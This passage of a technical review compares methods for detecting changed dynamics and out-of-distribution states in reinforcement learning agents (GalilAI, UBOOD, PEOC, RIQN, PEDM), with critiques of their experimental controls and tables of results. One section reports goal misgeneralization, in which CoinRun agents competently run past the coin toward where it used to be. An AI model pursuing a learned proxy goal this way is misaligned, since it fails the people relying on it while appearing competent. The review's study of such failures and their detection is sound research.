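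The absence of false positives might also be partly due to the test design. If the clean column uses the same masses as training, the belief set can contain an exact copy of the test environment. In a deterministic simulator with identical resets, the two copies produce the same trajectory for every action sequence, so no sensible clustering would separate them and GalilAI could hardly raise a false alarm. The baseline still could, because it trains new networks on each environment and they differ from seed to seed. The preprint doesn't clearly state whether the test masses were new.

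Sontakke and colleagues report the baseline's counts only in the cells of the figures and give no overall rates in the text. They conclude that simple extensions of model-based methods have low detection accuracy and a high false-positive rate. Without a rate for each type of error, readers can't tell whether the baseline confused clean and faulty environments or separated them well but had a badly placed threshold.

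### Missing controls

Besides the causal reasoning, at least three other differences could explain GalilAI's advantage: the data, the access to training environments and the threshold.

The difference in data probably matters most. GalilAI chooses actions that expose differences between environments, while the preprint doesn't specify the policy that recorded the baseline's data. If that policy rarely moved the broken motor, neither network ensemble could learn much about the fault, and any other method would have had trouble detecting it too. GalilAI also makes a paired comparison by resetting every environment and sending each one the same commands, so trajectories can differ only because of different physics or noise. The baseline's two recordings may cover different states, which adds errors unrelated to a fault.

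A fairer test would run each decision rule on each kind of data. Of the four combinations below, the 2021 comparison covered two.

| Data | Verdict from two learned models | Verdict from two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour, or a policy not chosen to expose changes | presumably the 2021 baseline | untested |
| GalilAI's chosen experiments | untested | GalilAI |

The comparison lacks its most useful control, a baseline trained on GalilAI's own experimental data. With the planner settings of *Causal Curiosity*, that data would consist of 1,800 transitions per environment, concentrated on a few revealing movements. Suppose the networks learn that the empty finger travels 10 cm in training and 5 cm in the test, with a variance of 0.04 in both. The KL divergence is then $5^2/(2 \times 0.04)$, or about 312, compared with 0.5 for the block that slid 0.2 too far in the earlier example.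 The baseline would probably detect this fault with almost any threshold. If it matched GalilAI on such data, GalilAI's advantage would be due to its choice of actions.

The opposite control would apply the two-cluster rule to random action sequences. If the rule still worked well, most of its performance would come from the paired comparison, and the search would be unnecessary. For a known robot, an even simpler control would be a handwritten sequence, such as moving each finger once with nothing in its grip.

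GalilAI can also return to several similar training environments during the test, while the baseline's formula uses only one, so it reacts to permitted changes such as a heavier block. Giving the baseline the same belief set and using the lowest divergence over its members would remove most of this disadvantage.

The threshold needs a separate control, because setting it at the mean can make a good score look bad. The invented clean and mild-fault scores in the previous section are well separated, with an AUROC of about 0.96. But in the grid, the baseline would show about five false alarms in each clean cell and look useless compared with GalilAI, which has none. If the threshold came from the environment under test, the faulty cells would also show about five alarms, which would fit the poor detection and frequent false alarms in the preprint's conclusion.

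Sontakke and colleagues could have checked this without training another network, by sweeping the threshold over all the divergences they computed and reporting AUROC. GalilAI's verdict has no such threshold, but its score could be the gap between clusters when the test environment is in a cluster by itself, and zero otherwise. Comparing both methods at the same false-alarm rate would also show whether GalilAI detects changes poorly near normal gravity because its verdict rule is too conservative or because the trajectories are similar. The capacity-matched tests of 2026 similarly equalise the conditions for passive detectors.

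Another concern applies only to GalilAI, which searches many action sequences for the one that best separates the environments and then bases its decision on that separation. If the sensors are noisy, the chosen sequence may have separated the test environment from the others by chance. Repeating it with fresh noise before deciding would guard against this with little extra effort.

### Active detection in 2025 and 2026

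There appears to be no published replication of the 2021 comparison. The general claim that choosing actions helps has better support from recent work on fault diagnosis. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) compares active and passive versions of a single method. Both keep a list of candidate fault models and update the probability of each as measurements arrive. The passive version uses whatever commands it is given, while the active one picks the command that best separates the candidates' predictions.

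The paper also gives a minimal example of a hidden motor fault, in which a system has two inputs and the fault halves the effect of the second. If the second input is always zero, the healthy and faulty models predict exactly the same measurements, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The paper measures how distinguishable two models are by the squared difference between their predictions, divided by the predicted variance. If the motor is at half strength and the variance is 0.04, a command $u$ gives $(0.5u)^2/0.04$, which is 6.25 for a command of 1 and about 0.06 for a command of 0.1.

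One test simulated a Mars satellite with faults that reduced the torque about one of three axes. The passive version failed to identify the fault in more than 45% of trials, even with a long window of measurements, while the active version's failure rate fell quickly as the window grew. With 500 trials per setting, the margin of error on a rate of 45% is about 4 percentage points. The active version's advantage was smaller in a system of two water tanks, where the passive version also improved with longer windows, though more slowly. How much active detection helps therefore depends on how clearly the fault already shows up under ordinary control.

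Kong and colleagues also avoid the problem that hid the mild motor fault in GalilAI's two-cluster search. Their method maximises the geometric mean of the separations between all pairs of candidate models. This mean is zero if any pair is indistinguishable, so a large separation between one pair cannot make up for no separation between another. However, their method needs a list of candidate faults in advance, whereas GalilAI needs no model of a broken motor. The satellite experiment also tests whether the method can identify the fault, which is harder than detecting that something is wrong.

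Other recent methods also design inputs to separate explanations. *ZETA* (2025), a software library for estimation and fault diagnosis in discrete-time systems, includes a method for linear systems that computes an input sequence to separate the sets of outputs the candidate models could produce. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) scores each possible input by how much it helps detect a fault and isolate its source, then searches for the best one.

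None of these addresses how often to test when most tests will find nothing. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Look*, study this in a simpler setting, where an agent observes one of several data streams at each step. They explain that an agent following its best learned policy cannot be relied on to notice changes quickly, so it needs some forced exploration. Their method favours the streams that currently give the strongest evidence of a change but restarts this choice at regular intervals. Without restarts, it would settle on whichever stream looked best before the change and might rarely check the one that changed.

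They also set the false-alarm rate explicitly. If the average time to a false alarm must be at least $\gamma$ steps, the delay of the best possible method is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{I},$$

where $I$ is the largest KL divergence, among the affected streams, between the data after and before the change. The approximation holds for very large $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$ and a divergence of 0.5, the delay is about 18 steps. If the most revealing stream has a divergence of only 0.05, it is about 184. This is a precise version of the argument for choosing good experiments, but the main result assumes that the agent knows the distributions before and after the change. Watching a stream also has no effect on the system, whereas a robot's test action may drop the block.

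Passive data are sometimes enough. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) diagnoses faults in two simulated pumps from existing recordings, because the commands to the pumps varied independently and so carried information about each pump's separate effect. It can also return "not determined", which would be the right answer for a robot that lifts every block with two fingers and has never moved the third. GalilAI's rule, by contrast, allows only yes or no. The 2026 benchmark by Mittag and colleagues includes a related fault that alters the dynamics only when the agent takes one particular action. A policy that often takes this action will produce plenty of evidence without deliberate experiments.

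## Uncertainty in the agent's own value function and policy

*GalilAI* (Sontakke et al., 2021) gives "a lack of prior work in the field" as the reason for its two-model baseline. However, a group at LMU Munich had already published three papers on simple detectors for RL in 2019 and 2020. These detectors need no transition model because they reuse a network that the agent trains anyway, either the one that estimates how much reward an action will bring or the one that picks the action. The Munich experiments changed the layout of the task but not its physics, so *GalilAI*'s claim about prior work is easier to defend if it refers only to changed physics.

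### Variance in the predicted value

Many agents learn an action-value function $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Q-learning starts from a guess and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward received and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The agent then takes the action with the highest value. Suppose that each move on a grid costs 1 and the move that reaches the target earns 100. Without discounting, a state four moves from the target has a value of $-3 + 100 = 97$.

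*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a value network's epistemic uncertainty, estimated in two ways, reveals states that the agent never encountered in training.

Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction several times, switching off a random selection of neurons each time, and takes the variance of the results. One study used ten passes through a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Each neuron stayed on with probability 0.95, so about three in each layer were off on any one pass. A variant called concrete dropout learns each layer's dropout rate during training.

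Bootstrapped heads are an ensemble of ten output layers that share the same hidden layers, which takes less compute than training separate networks. The uncertainty is again the variance of the predictions. A random mask determines which heads are trained on each data point. In the 2019 experiment, each head had a 0.2 probability of being trained on a given point, so each point trained two heads on average and about 11% of points trained none. One version also added the output of a fixed, untrained network, called a prior, to the heads. The heads learn to compensate for the prior only where there are data.

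The experiment used a 12-by-4 grid with a wall in the middle. In training, the agent started in the left half and had to reach a target in the right half. The test used the mirrored layout, with the two halves swapped. With bootstrapped heads, uncertainty in the training layout fell as the agent learned, and uncertainty in the mirrored layout was higher throughout training. The prior widened this gap. With both forms of dropout, uncertainty sometimes rose during training, and at some stages it was higher in the training layout than in the mirrored one. The results are averages over 30 evaluation runs, which can hide a lot of overlap between individual steps, so they show the direction of the difference but not a detection rate.

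Sedlmeier and colleagues had expected trouble from ordinary dropout, since its randomness doesn't shrink as data accumulate. A simplified calculation illustrates this. If a prediction is the sum of contributions $c_i$ from neurons that each stay on with probability $p$, its variance is

$$p(1-p)\sum_i c_i^2.$$

This formula does not include the amount of data. With $p = 0.95$ and ten neurons contributing 1 each, the variance is about 0.5. If training raises each contribution to 10 because the agent has learned to reach the target, the variance rises to about 48. This may be why the measured uncertainty sometimes grew with experience. Concrete dropout did no better in this test, although it can adapt its rates to the data and so should have avoided the problem.

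### UBOOD, a classifier based on value uncertainty

To turn the variance into a verdict, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a one-class classifier, meaning one that has only normal examples to learn from. They named it UBOOD. It flags a state and action if their uncertainty exceeds

$$c = \overline{U} + \sigma(U),$$

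the mean uncertainty over the training data plus one standard deviation. This is stricter than a threshold at the mean, but if the uncertainties followed a normal distribution, about 16% of normal steps would still exceed it. That is roughly 79 false alarms in a 500-step episode. Sedlmeier and colleagues present the rule as a first solution that others can refine.

They tested UBOOD on a similar grid and on a modified version of LunarLander, in which a simulated rocket has to land on a pad. During training on the grid, the agent started in columns 0 to 4 and the target was in columns 7 to 11. Each successive test configuration shifted the starting columns one step to the right and the target columns one step to the left. In LunarLander, the pad moved in stages from the upper left towards the lower right. The pad's position was part of the state, so a new position gave the network an input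 it had not seen.

With bootstrapped heads, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) ranged on the grid from 0.674 in the mildest configuration to 0.958 in the most different one tested, and reached 0.903 in LunarLander. Concrete dropout made 40 or 80 passes per prediction, but its F1 score varied between 0.020 and 0.738 on the grid and between 0.280 and 0.484 in LunarLander, with no clear relation to the size of the change.

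The low end of the bootstrap range is weaker than it looks, because a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.667 (precision 0.5, recall 1) if normal and anomalous steps are equally common. The mildest configuration may also be impossible to classify well. Its starting columns were 1 to 5 and its target columns 6 to 10, and four of the five columns in each range had already occurred in training. About 64% of the combinations of starting and target column were familiar, yet the scoring counted every step as anomalous. The familiar share falls to 36%, 16%, 4% and 0% in the next four configurations, so part of the improvement in F1 is probably due to more accurate labels.

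The bootstrap uncertainty rose as the agent's return fell, which is a more useful result for an operator. The dropout uncertainty did not consistently follow this pattern. For example, it dropped sharply between the second and third grid configurations, although the return also fell.

### The entropy of the policy

UBOOD requires an agent that learns action values. Other agents learn a policy directly, as a probability for each action, and for these Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, proposed PEOC. Its score is the entropy of the policy's action distribution:

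$$H(\pi(s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, if all $n$ actions are equally likely. Good behaviour is usually not random, so training should lower the entropy in the states the agent visits. PEOC assumes that entropy stays higher in other states.

The test used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. A generator produces the levels, so it was easy to train each policy on four levels and test it on new ones. Of 40 trained policies, the comparison used the 8 that reached the maximum return. The competing methods were three one-class classifiers fitted to images from the training levels. One was an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each image and uses the reconstruction error as its score. The other two,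 SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, generate artificial outliers to train against.

| Detector | Median AUROC over 8 policies |
|---|---|
| PEOC, policy after the first training update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| PEOC, final policy | 0.63 |

The final policy, which an operator would deploy, had the worst median AUROC, with values from 0.52 to 0.76. A snapshot saved after the first update, when the agent had barely begun to learn, did better. This fits poorly with the reasoning behind PEOC, because most of the fall in entropy happens later. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the images and later keeps only those that matter for reward. Another possibility is that the final policy had learned to handle some of the new levels and so had low entropy there too. An early snapshot is easy to save, but the evidence for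 relying on one is weak because it comes from eight policies in one game.

### Confidently wrong

The following invented example has four actions, so the maximum entropy is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The target is always somewhere to the agent's right.

| Situation | Left, right, up, down | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar grid, target straight to the right | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | reaches the target |
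| Familiar grid, target diagonally above | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | reaches the target by either route |
| Unfamiliar layout | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 | 1.28 | uncertain |
| First grid again, but a fault swaps left and right | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | moves away from the target |

An entropy threshold of 0.5 flags the harmless second case but misses the fault, because the policy receives the same state as in the first row and so must produce the same probabilities. The agent then ends up against the left wall, where it may well have been during training, and keeps trying to go right with an entropy of 0.17.

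CoinRun provides a real example of a confidently wrong policy, although the physics did not change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents tended to run competently past the coin to the end of the level. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) let such an agent call on an expert whenever its action distribution was uncertain. The study tested entropy and four related scores on 1,000 levels, using a range of thresholds taken from training runs for each score.

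The agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin. It asked mostly at the far right wall, where the coin should have been and the level failed to end. With each of the five scores, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, but it did clearly worse than when it asked equally often at random times. Random requests probably worked better because more of them came early in the level, while the expert could still guide the agent to the coin. The experiment measures the value of the help rather than detection accuracy, but a score that does worse than random timing isn't a good warning signal.

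To find the cause, Trinh and colleagues trained two further policies, directly on the test levels, to decide when to ask. The one that received the game images asked in 11.4% of steps with the coin on screen and never without it. The one that received only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin on screen and 13.4% without it. They conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all, since running right had always been enough to earn the reward. If so, no score computed from those features could have detected that the coin had moved.

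### Changed physics and corrupted images

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) modified three standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (cartpole), swinging up a pendulum, and the video game Pong. For the first two, they changed physical parameters such as gravity, mass and length, in cartpole from a tenth to ten times the default. For Pong, they corrupted the images with noise, blur or pixelation. They then looked for versions in which the trained agent failed and tested the detectors on those.

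The detectors were Monte Carlo dropout, DropConnect (which switches off individual weights instead of neurons), and ensembles of separately initialised networks. The score was the standard deviation of the predictions. The table gives the mean AUROC and its standard deviation over five trials for some of the versions.

| Change | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, pole 4 times as long | – | 0.880 ± 0.089 | 0.883 ± 0.064 |
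| Pendulum, 5 times the gravity | 0.661 ± 0.060 | 0.586 ± 0.021 | – |
| Pendulum, 5 times the mass | 0.684 ± 0.031 | 0.596 ± 0.086 | – |
| Pendulum, a tenth of the length | – | – | 0.602 ± 0.014 |
| Pong, weaker Gaussian noise | – | 0.681 ± 0.022 | 0.635 ± 0.011 |
| Pong, stronger Gaussian noise | – | 0.815 ± 0.012 | 0.825 ± 0.005 |
| Pong, motion blur | – | 0.695 ± 0.011 | 0.897 ± 0.011 |
| Pong, pixelation | – | 0.589 ± 0.012 | 0.823 ± 0.000 |

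Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that ensembles detect out-of-distribution environments best overall and vary least between trials. The evidence for this is strong only for blurred and pixelated images. On cartpole, ensembles and DropConnect tie on the only version for which both are reported. On the pendulum, the ensemble is reported on different versions from the other two methods, and its scores are low anyway.

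The paper's main tables give the best of the five trials, which favors the less stable methods. On cartpole with eight times normal gravity, DropConnect's best trial reached 0.992, but its mean was 0.824 and its worst trial 0.693. The ensembles' small spread on Pong may also be misleading. With pixelation, which involves no randomness, all five trials gave the same AUROC to three decimals, so the trials probably reused one trained ensemble, and the spread probably comes from random noise in the images rather than differences between training runs.

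Stronger corruption was sometimes harder to detect. The ensemble's AUROC fell from 0.823 to 0.634 as the pixelation became coarser, so its members' predictions can converge again as the input becomes more corrupted. Mittag and colleagues cite this benchmark in support of their own disagreement detector, but they advise treating disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not as a complete anomaly score.

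Value uncertainty may have done well on cartpole because it responds to unusual pole positions, not directly to the changed physics. The benchmark selected changes that made the agent fail, and a failing agent lets the pole tip into positions that were rare in training.

### What the variance leaves out

Both kinds of score depend only on the current state and, for value scores, the action. Sedlmeier and colleagues base UBOOD on an older result that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data. If that holds, UBOOD is close to a density score over states and actions and, like such a score, cannot detect a changed transition between ordinary states.

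Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, provide a formula that makes the gap precise. If an ensemble's predictions have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the true value in the new environment is $Q^t$, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + (\mu - Q^t)^2.$$

Suppose that three networks predict values of 96, 97 and 98, but a slippery floor has reduced the true value to 50. The squared error of their mean prediction is $47^2 = 2{,}209$, but the detector measures only the variance of the predictions, which is 0.67.

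Danesh and colleagues nevertheless argue that any change in the physics forces a proportional change in the true value, and that the variance will reliably detect this change. Neither claim holds in general. Their proof of the first uses an upper bound where it needs a lower one, and the claim is false when every time step earns the same reward, because the values are then the same whatever the physics. The second fails because a change in the true value has no effect on networks that have already finished training. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that low variance is not enough to show that an environment is familiar.

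UARL works around the problem by training the networks to disagree on data from simulated environments with altered mass, friction or noise, which resembles giving the detector examples of faults in advance. In a simulated four-legged robot with altered mass, it consistently separated familiar from unfamiliar environments through several rounds of training. Of the existing ensemble methods tested, PBRL and RORL failed to separate them, while EDAC and DARL did so only at some stages. This is the closest thing to a recent retest of value uncertainty under changed physics, and it suggests that ordinary ensembles are unreliable for detecting such changes. The text puts the detection threshold at the 5th percentile of variances from familiar environments, which would flag 95% of normal runs, so this is presumably an error for the 95th.

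They also used the variance to decide whether a policy was ready for ANYmal, a real four-legged robot. They recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the robot and computed the variance offline. The variance was too high for a policy trained with up to 1 kg of added or removed mass, but acceptable after further training with up to 3 kg. The accepted policy then walked on three surfaces with a 3 kg load without failing. The reported hardware trials don't include the rejected policy, so it is unknown whether that policy would have failed on the robot.

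Policy entropy has not been retested in a comparable way under changed physics, but it is still used. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum, $\log n$ for $n$ actions, and has a learning agent consult a vision-language model whenever the result exceeds a fixed threshold. It cites PEOC as evidence that entropy is a useful signal of uncertainty. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison of 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert. No method was consistently the best across 19 environments with unfamiliar tasks.

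## Prediction error as a sign of changed dynamics

Prediction error can reveal a slippery floor at the robot's first slip, whereas value uncertainty and policy entropy are unaffected until the robot reaches an unusual state. Two studies tested this idea in RL. Danesh and Fern's *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) forecasts observations with a recurrent network, while PEDM, the detector by Haider and colleagues, predicts each next state with an ensemble of PNNs. Both detectors train only on data from the normal environment.

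### Forecasting observations with a recurrent network

Danesh and Fern call their predictor a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN). *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the original implicit quantile network to estimate the full distribution of an agent's future reward. The network receives a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 along with its usual input and returns the value that the outcome should stay below with probability $\tau$. In training, the loss per unit of error is $\tau$ when the prediction is too low and $1-\tau$ when it is too high. With $\tau = 0.9$, an underestimate adds nine times as much loss as an overestimate of the same size, so the network learns to output a value that exceeds 90% of the outcomes.

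Given random values of $\tau$, the network outputs samples from its predicted distribution. Unlike a PNN's Gaussian, this distribution can have two peaks, so it can represent a grip that either holds or slips.

Danesh and Fern add a memory layer of 64 units, which carries information forward from earlier observations. The network receives no actions, but it can still learn the combined effect of policy and physics because a fixed policy picks its actions from the observations. If the policy acts partly at random, the network's forecasts will be noisier than those of a model that receives the actions.

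To forecast several steps ahead, RIQN samples the next observation, treats it as if it had really occurred, samples the one after that, and so on. The anomaly score at time $t$ compares the actual observation $f_t$ with forecasts made $\Delta$ steps earlier:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|f_t - \hat f_t^{(i)}\big|_1 .$$

This is the average absolute error over $N = 40$ samples, eight from each of five networks. Four samples per network gave worse results, and 32 or 128 were no better than eight.

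A longer horizon $\Delta$ should help with slow faults. If a sensor drifts by 0.001 per step, a one-step forecast starts from a reading that has already drifted and misses the next one by 0.001, while a forecast made 20 steps earlier misses by 0.02. Danesh and Fern found that longer horizons improved the detection of sensor drift. For most other sensor faults, $\Delta = 1$ was best because these faults take effect immediately and a longer horizon spreads the score over time. For changed dynamics, the horizon made little difference, with a slight advantage for $\Delta = 1$.

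### What the quantile network gained over simpler predictors

The benchmark covers seven simulated tasks: Acrobot, CartPole, LunarLander, Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. It includes eight types of anomaly of varying intensity, some in the sensors and some in the dynamics. Each combination of task and anomaly type has 10,000 clean trajectories for training and 1,000 test trajectories, in which the anomaly begins at a random time and lasts until the end.

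Danesh and Fern compared RIQN with three simpler predictors. The first is RIQN with its samples averaged at each step, which removes most of the randomness from the forecasts. The second is a deterministic recurrent network that outputs a single prediction. The third and simplest is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It has no memory, so it receives a fixed window of past observations. The table shows their published results for $\Delta = 1$, averaged over the seven tasks. The last column is an added calculation, explained below.

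| Predictor | AUROC, sensor faults | AUROC, changed dynamics | Delay, changed dynamics (steps) | False alarms per normal step | Delay of random alarms at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIQN | 0.96 | 0.83 | 4.2 | 10% | 10.2 |
| RIQN with averaged samples | 0.97 | 0.82 | 6.2 | 12% | 8.7 |
| Deterministic recurrent network | 0.97 | 0.78 | 7.2 | 14% | 7.2 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.77 | 8.1 | 16% | 6.6 |

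For changed dynamics, RIQN's AUROC was about 5 points higher than the deterministic network's on average, with gains ranging from 0.4 points on Acrobot and HalfCheetah to 10 on Walker2D. Averaging RIQN's samples lowered AUROC by less than a point on average and improved it on four of the seven tasks. The benefit may therefore come more from how RIQN is trained than from its varied forecasts. Danesh and Fern, however, credit the sampling, because RIQN did better than the averaged version over all their settings.

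Two simpler components, the ensemble and the memory, mattered at least as much. Using five networks instead of one raised RIQN's overall AUROC by 3 to 8 points, depending on the task. Replacing the memory with a window of past observations lowered overall AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78 on Acrobot and from 0.87 to 0.80 on Ant. The ensemble comparison covered only RIQN, so it is unclear whether a deterministic network would benefit as much from an ensemble.

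RIQN, the more elaborate predictor, has no clear advantage in detecting sensor faults, but the Walker2D results look odd. On that task, RIQN has the lowest AUROC of the four methods, at 0.74, while the random forest reaches almost 1.00. On each of the other six tasks, the random forest is the worst, at 0.78 to 0.84. The Walker2D values may be listed in reverse order. Excluding Walker2D, RIQN averages 0.99 and the deterministic network 0.97.

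Another discrepancy is harder to explain. RIQN's average for sensor faults at $\Delta = 1$ is 100% on Acrobot, LunarLander and Ant, so it must have scored 100% on every type of sensor fault in these environments. Yet the text describes sensor drift as much harder to detect than the other sensor faults at this horizon.

### Alarms on one normal step in ten

Danesh and Fern turned the scores into alarms with the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method. In its classic form, CUSUM adds the score's excess over its normal level to a running total at each step, then subtracts a small allowance called the drift. It resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Danesh and Fern used a threshold of 0.01 and a drift of 0.0018. If the normal score is 0.050 and a fault raises it to 0.054, the total grows by 0.0022 per step and passes the threshold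 on the fifth step.

RIQN detected changed dynamics after 4.2 steps on average, but it also raised a false alarm on 10% of normal steps. Even random alarms at that rate would detect a fault after only 10 steps on average, because if each step has an independent probability $p$ of an alarm, the first one comes after $1/p$ steps on average.

The last column of the table shows the average result of applying this formula to each task's false-alarm rate. RIQN is clearly faster than random alarms at the same rate, the deterministic network is no faster, and the random forest is slower. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detectors, because CUSUM alarms tend to come in runs, and random alarms grouped the same way would have longer gaps between runs. Still, a delay of seven or eight steps at these false-alarm rates is little evidence of detection.

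Danesh and Fern consider false-alarm rates around 10% far too high for practical use and want them lower by orders of magnitude. They expect better tuning of CUSUM to help a little but think the problem needs a different approach. Longer horizons increased the delay by roughly $\Delta$ without improving the false-alarm rate.

### How PEDM computes its score

Haider and colleagues limited PEDM to one-step predictions because learned transition models are accurate over short horizons but get much worse over long ones. Their model also receives the action as input.

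1. Run the trained policy in its normal environment for 50 episodes. Use 45 for training and keep 5 for validation.
2. Train five PNNs, each on its own bootstrap sample of the training data, to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. At each step in deployment, draw 200 possible next states from each network's Gaussian, which gives 1,000 samples.
4. When the real next state arrives, compute the squared error of every sample, averaged over the coordinates of the state.
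5. Combine the 1,000 errors into one score, and flag the transition if the score reaches a threshold set on the validation episodes.

For a state with $d$ coordinates, the error of one sample $\hat s'$ is

$$e(\hat s', s') = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\hat s'_i - s'_i)^2 .$$

The formula does not divide by the predicted variance, so unless the states are normalised, a coordinate with a large numerical scale dominates the result. The variance still affects the result indirectly, because a network that predicts a larger variance produces more widely spread samples.

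### Why the smallest error worked best

The fifth step needs a rule for combining the errors, and Haider and colleagues tried the minimum, median, mean and maximum. The minimum worked best in all their scenarios. They reason that a single correct prediction is enough to count a transition as normal, even if most are wrong.

An example with two networks and three samples from each shows how much the choice can matter. In the normal case, the block is in a position that only the first network has learned well. The first network's samples for the block's next height are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the second network's are 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9. The block's actual next height is 1.0. In the faulty case, the position is familiar to both networks and each gives 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, but a damaged motor moves the block to 1.5.

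| Rule | Normal step, networks disagree | Faulty step, networks agree |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0.16 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Maximum | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Only the minimum gives the faulty step the higher score. The mean puts the two steps in the wrong order because it includes the spread of the predictions. For one coordinate and many samples, it approaches

$$\sigma_*^2 + (\mu_* - s')^2,$$

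where $\mu_*$ and $\sigma_*^2$ are the ensemble's combined mean and variance. The first term contains the networks' disagreement and the expected noise, both of which can be high in normal operation. RIQN's score is an average over samples too, so it has the same weakness.

But the minimum can miss a real fault. If the second network had wrongly predicted 1.5 for the faulty step, the score would be zero. With enough samples, some will land near almost any outcome by chance. Out of 1,000 draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian, one or two should fall more than three standard deviations above the mean. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum would approach zero with a large enough sample, even for anomalies, but they didn't observe this with 200 draws per network. Their states have between 5 and 23 coordinates, and a sample rarely matches the outcome in all of them at once.

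They also compared this sampled score with two scores computed directly from the predicted Gaussians: the likelihood of the observed state and the probability of an outcome at least as extreme. On CartPole, which has 5 coordinates, both had AUROCs of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for sampling. On HalfCheetah, which has 23, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.85, compared with 0.93 for sampling.

Haider and colleagues attribute the gap to the very low likelihoods that even normal states receive when the state has many dimensions. This cannot be the whole reason, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and lowering all the likelihoods together wouldn't change that order. Underestimated variances are a more likely cause. If a network predicts one coordinate with a variance of 0.0001 and misses by 0.05, the miss adds 12.5 to the negative log-likelihood. The same miss adds about 0.0001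 to the sampled score for 20 coordinates.

### Minor and severe disturbances

Haider and colleagues describe a change in the environment as a function $\Gamma$ that turns the training MDP $M$ into another MDP, $\Gamma(M)$. They consider only two extremes, minor disturbances, where $\Gamma(M) \approx M$, and severe ones, where $\Gamma(M) \neq M$, though they accept that many real cases fall in between. Only a severe disturbance should hurt the policy and raise an alarm.

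Haider and colleagues applied five types of disturbance to CartPole, HalfCheetah and two robot-arm tasks. In Reacher the arm moves to a target, and in Pusher it pushes an object. The disturbances multiplied the mass of every body part, multiplied the action, added a constant to the action, added random noise to it, or pushed on one body part with a constant force. Minor versions changed the original values by 1%, and severe ones by up to 100%. The external force had no original value to scale, so it was either weak or strong. They chose the severe settings separately for each task, to visibly affect the policy without ruining it.

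The policy was trained with TD3, a standard RL algorithm for continuous actions. The experiment ran 100 episodes for each disturbance. In each episode, the disturbance began at a random step and lasted until the end, so about half of all transitions were anomalous.

The baselines include density estimates using a single Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats points that need few splits to isolate as anomalies. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training points, and LSTM uses the prediction error of a recurrent network. KNN+ and LSTM+ also receive the action as input. RIQN is a reimplementation. Each cell gives the result for minor disturbances, then for severe ones.

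| | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | 0% / −2% | 0% / −15% | −1% / −9% | −1% / +12% |
| Gaussian | 0.27 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.23 / 0.58 | 0.43 / 0.50 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.25 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.71 | 0.42 / 0.66 |
| Isolation forest | 0.23 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.57 | 0.39 / 0.49 |
| KNN | 0.27 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.92 | 0.44 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.78 |
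| KNN+ | 0.29 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.44 / 0.81 | 0.55 / 0.76 |
| LSTM | 0.35 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.29 / 0.59 | 0.31 / 0.55 |
| LSTM+ | 0.30 / 0.64 | 0.50 / 0.84 | 0.27 / 0.68 | 0.31 / 0.57 |
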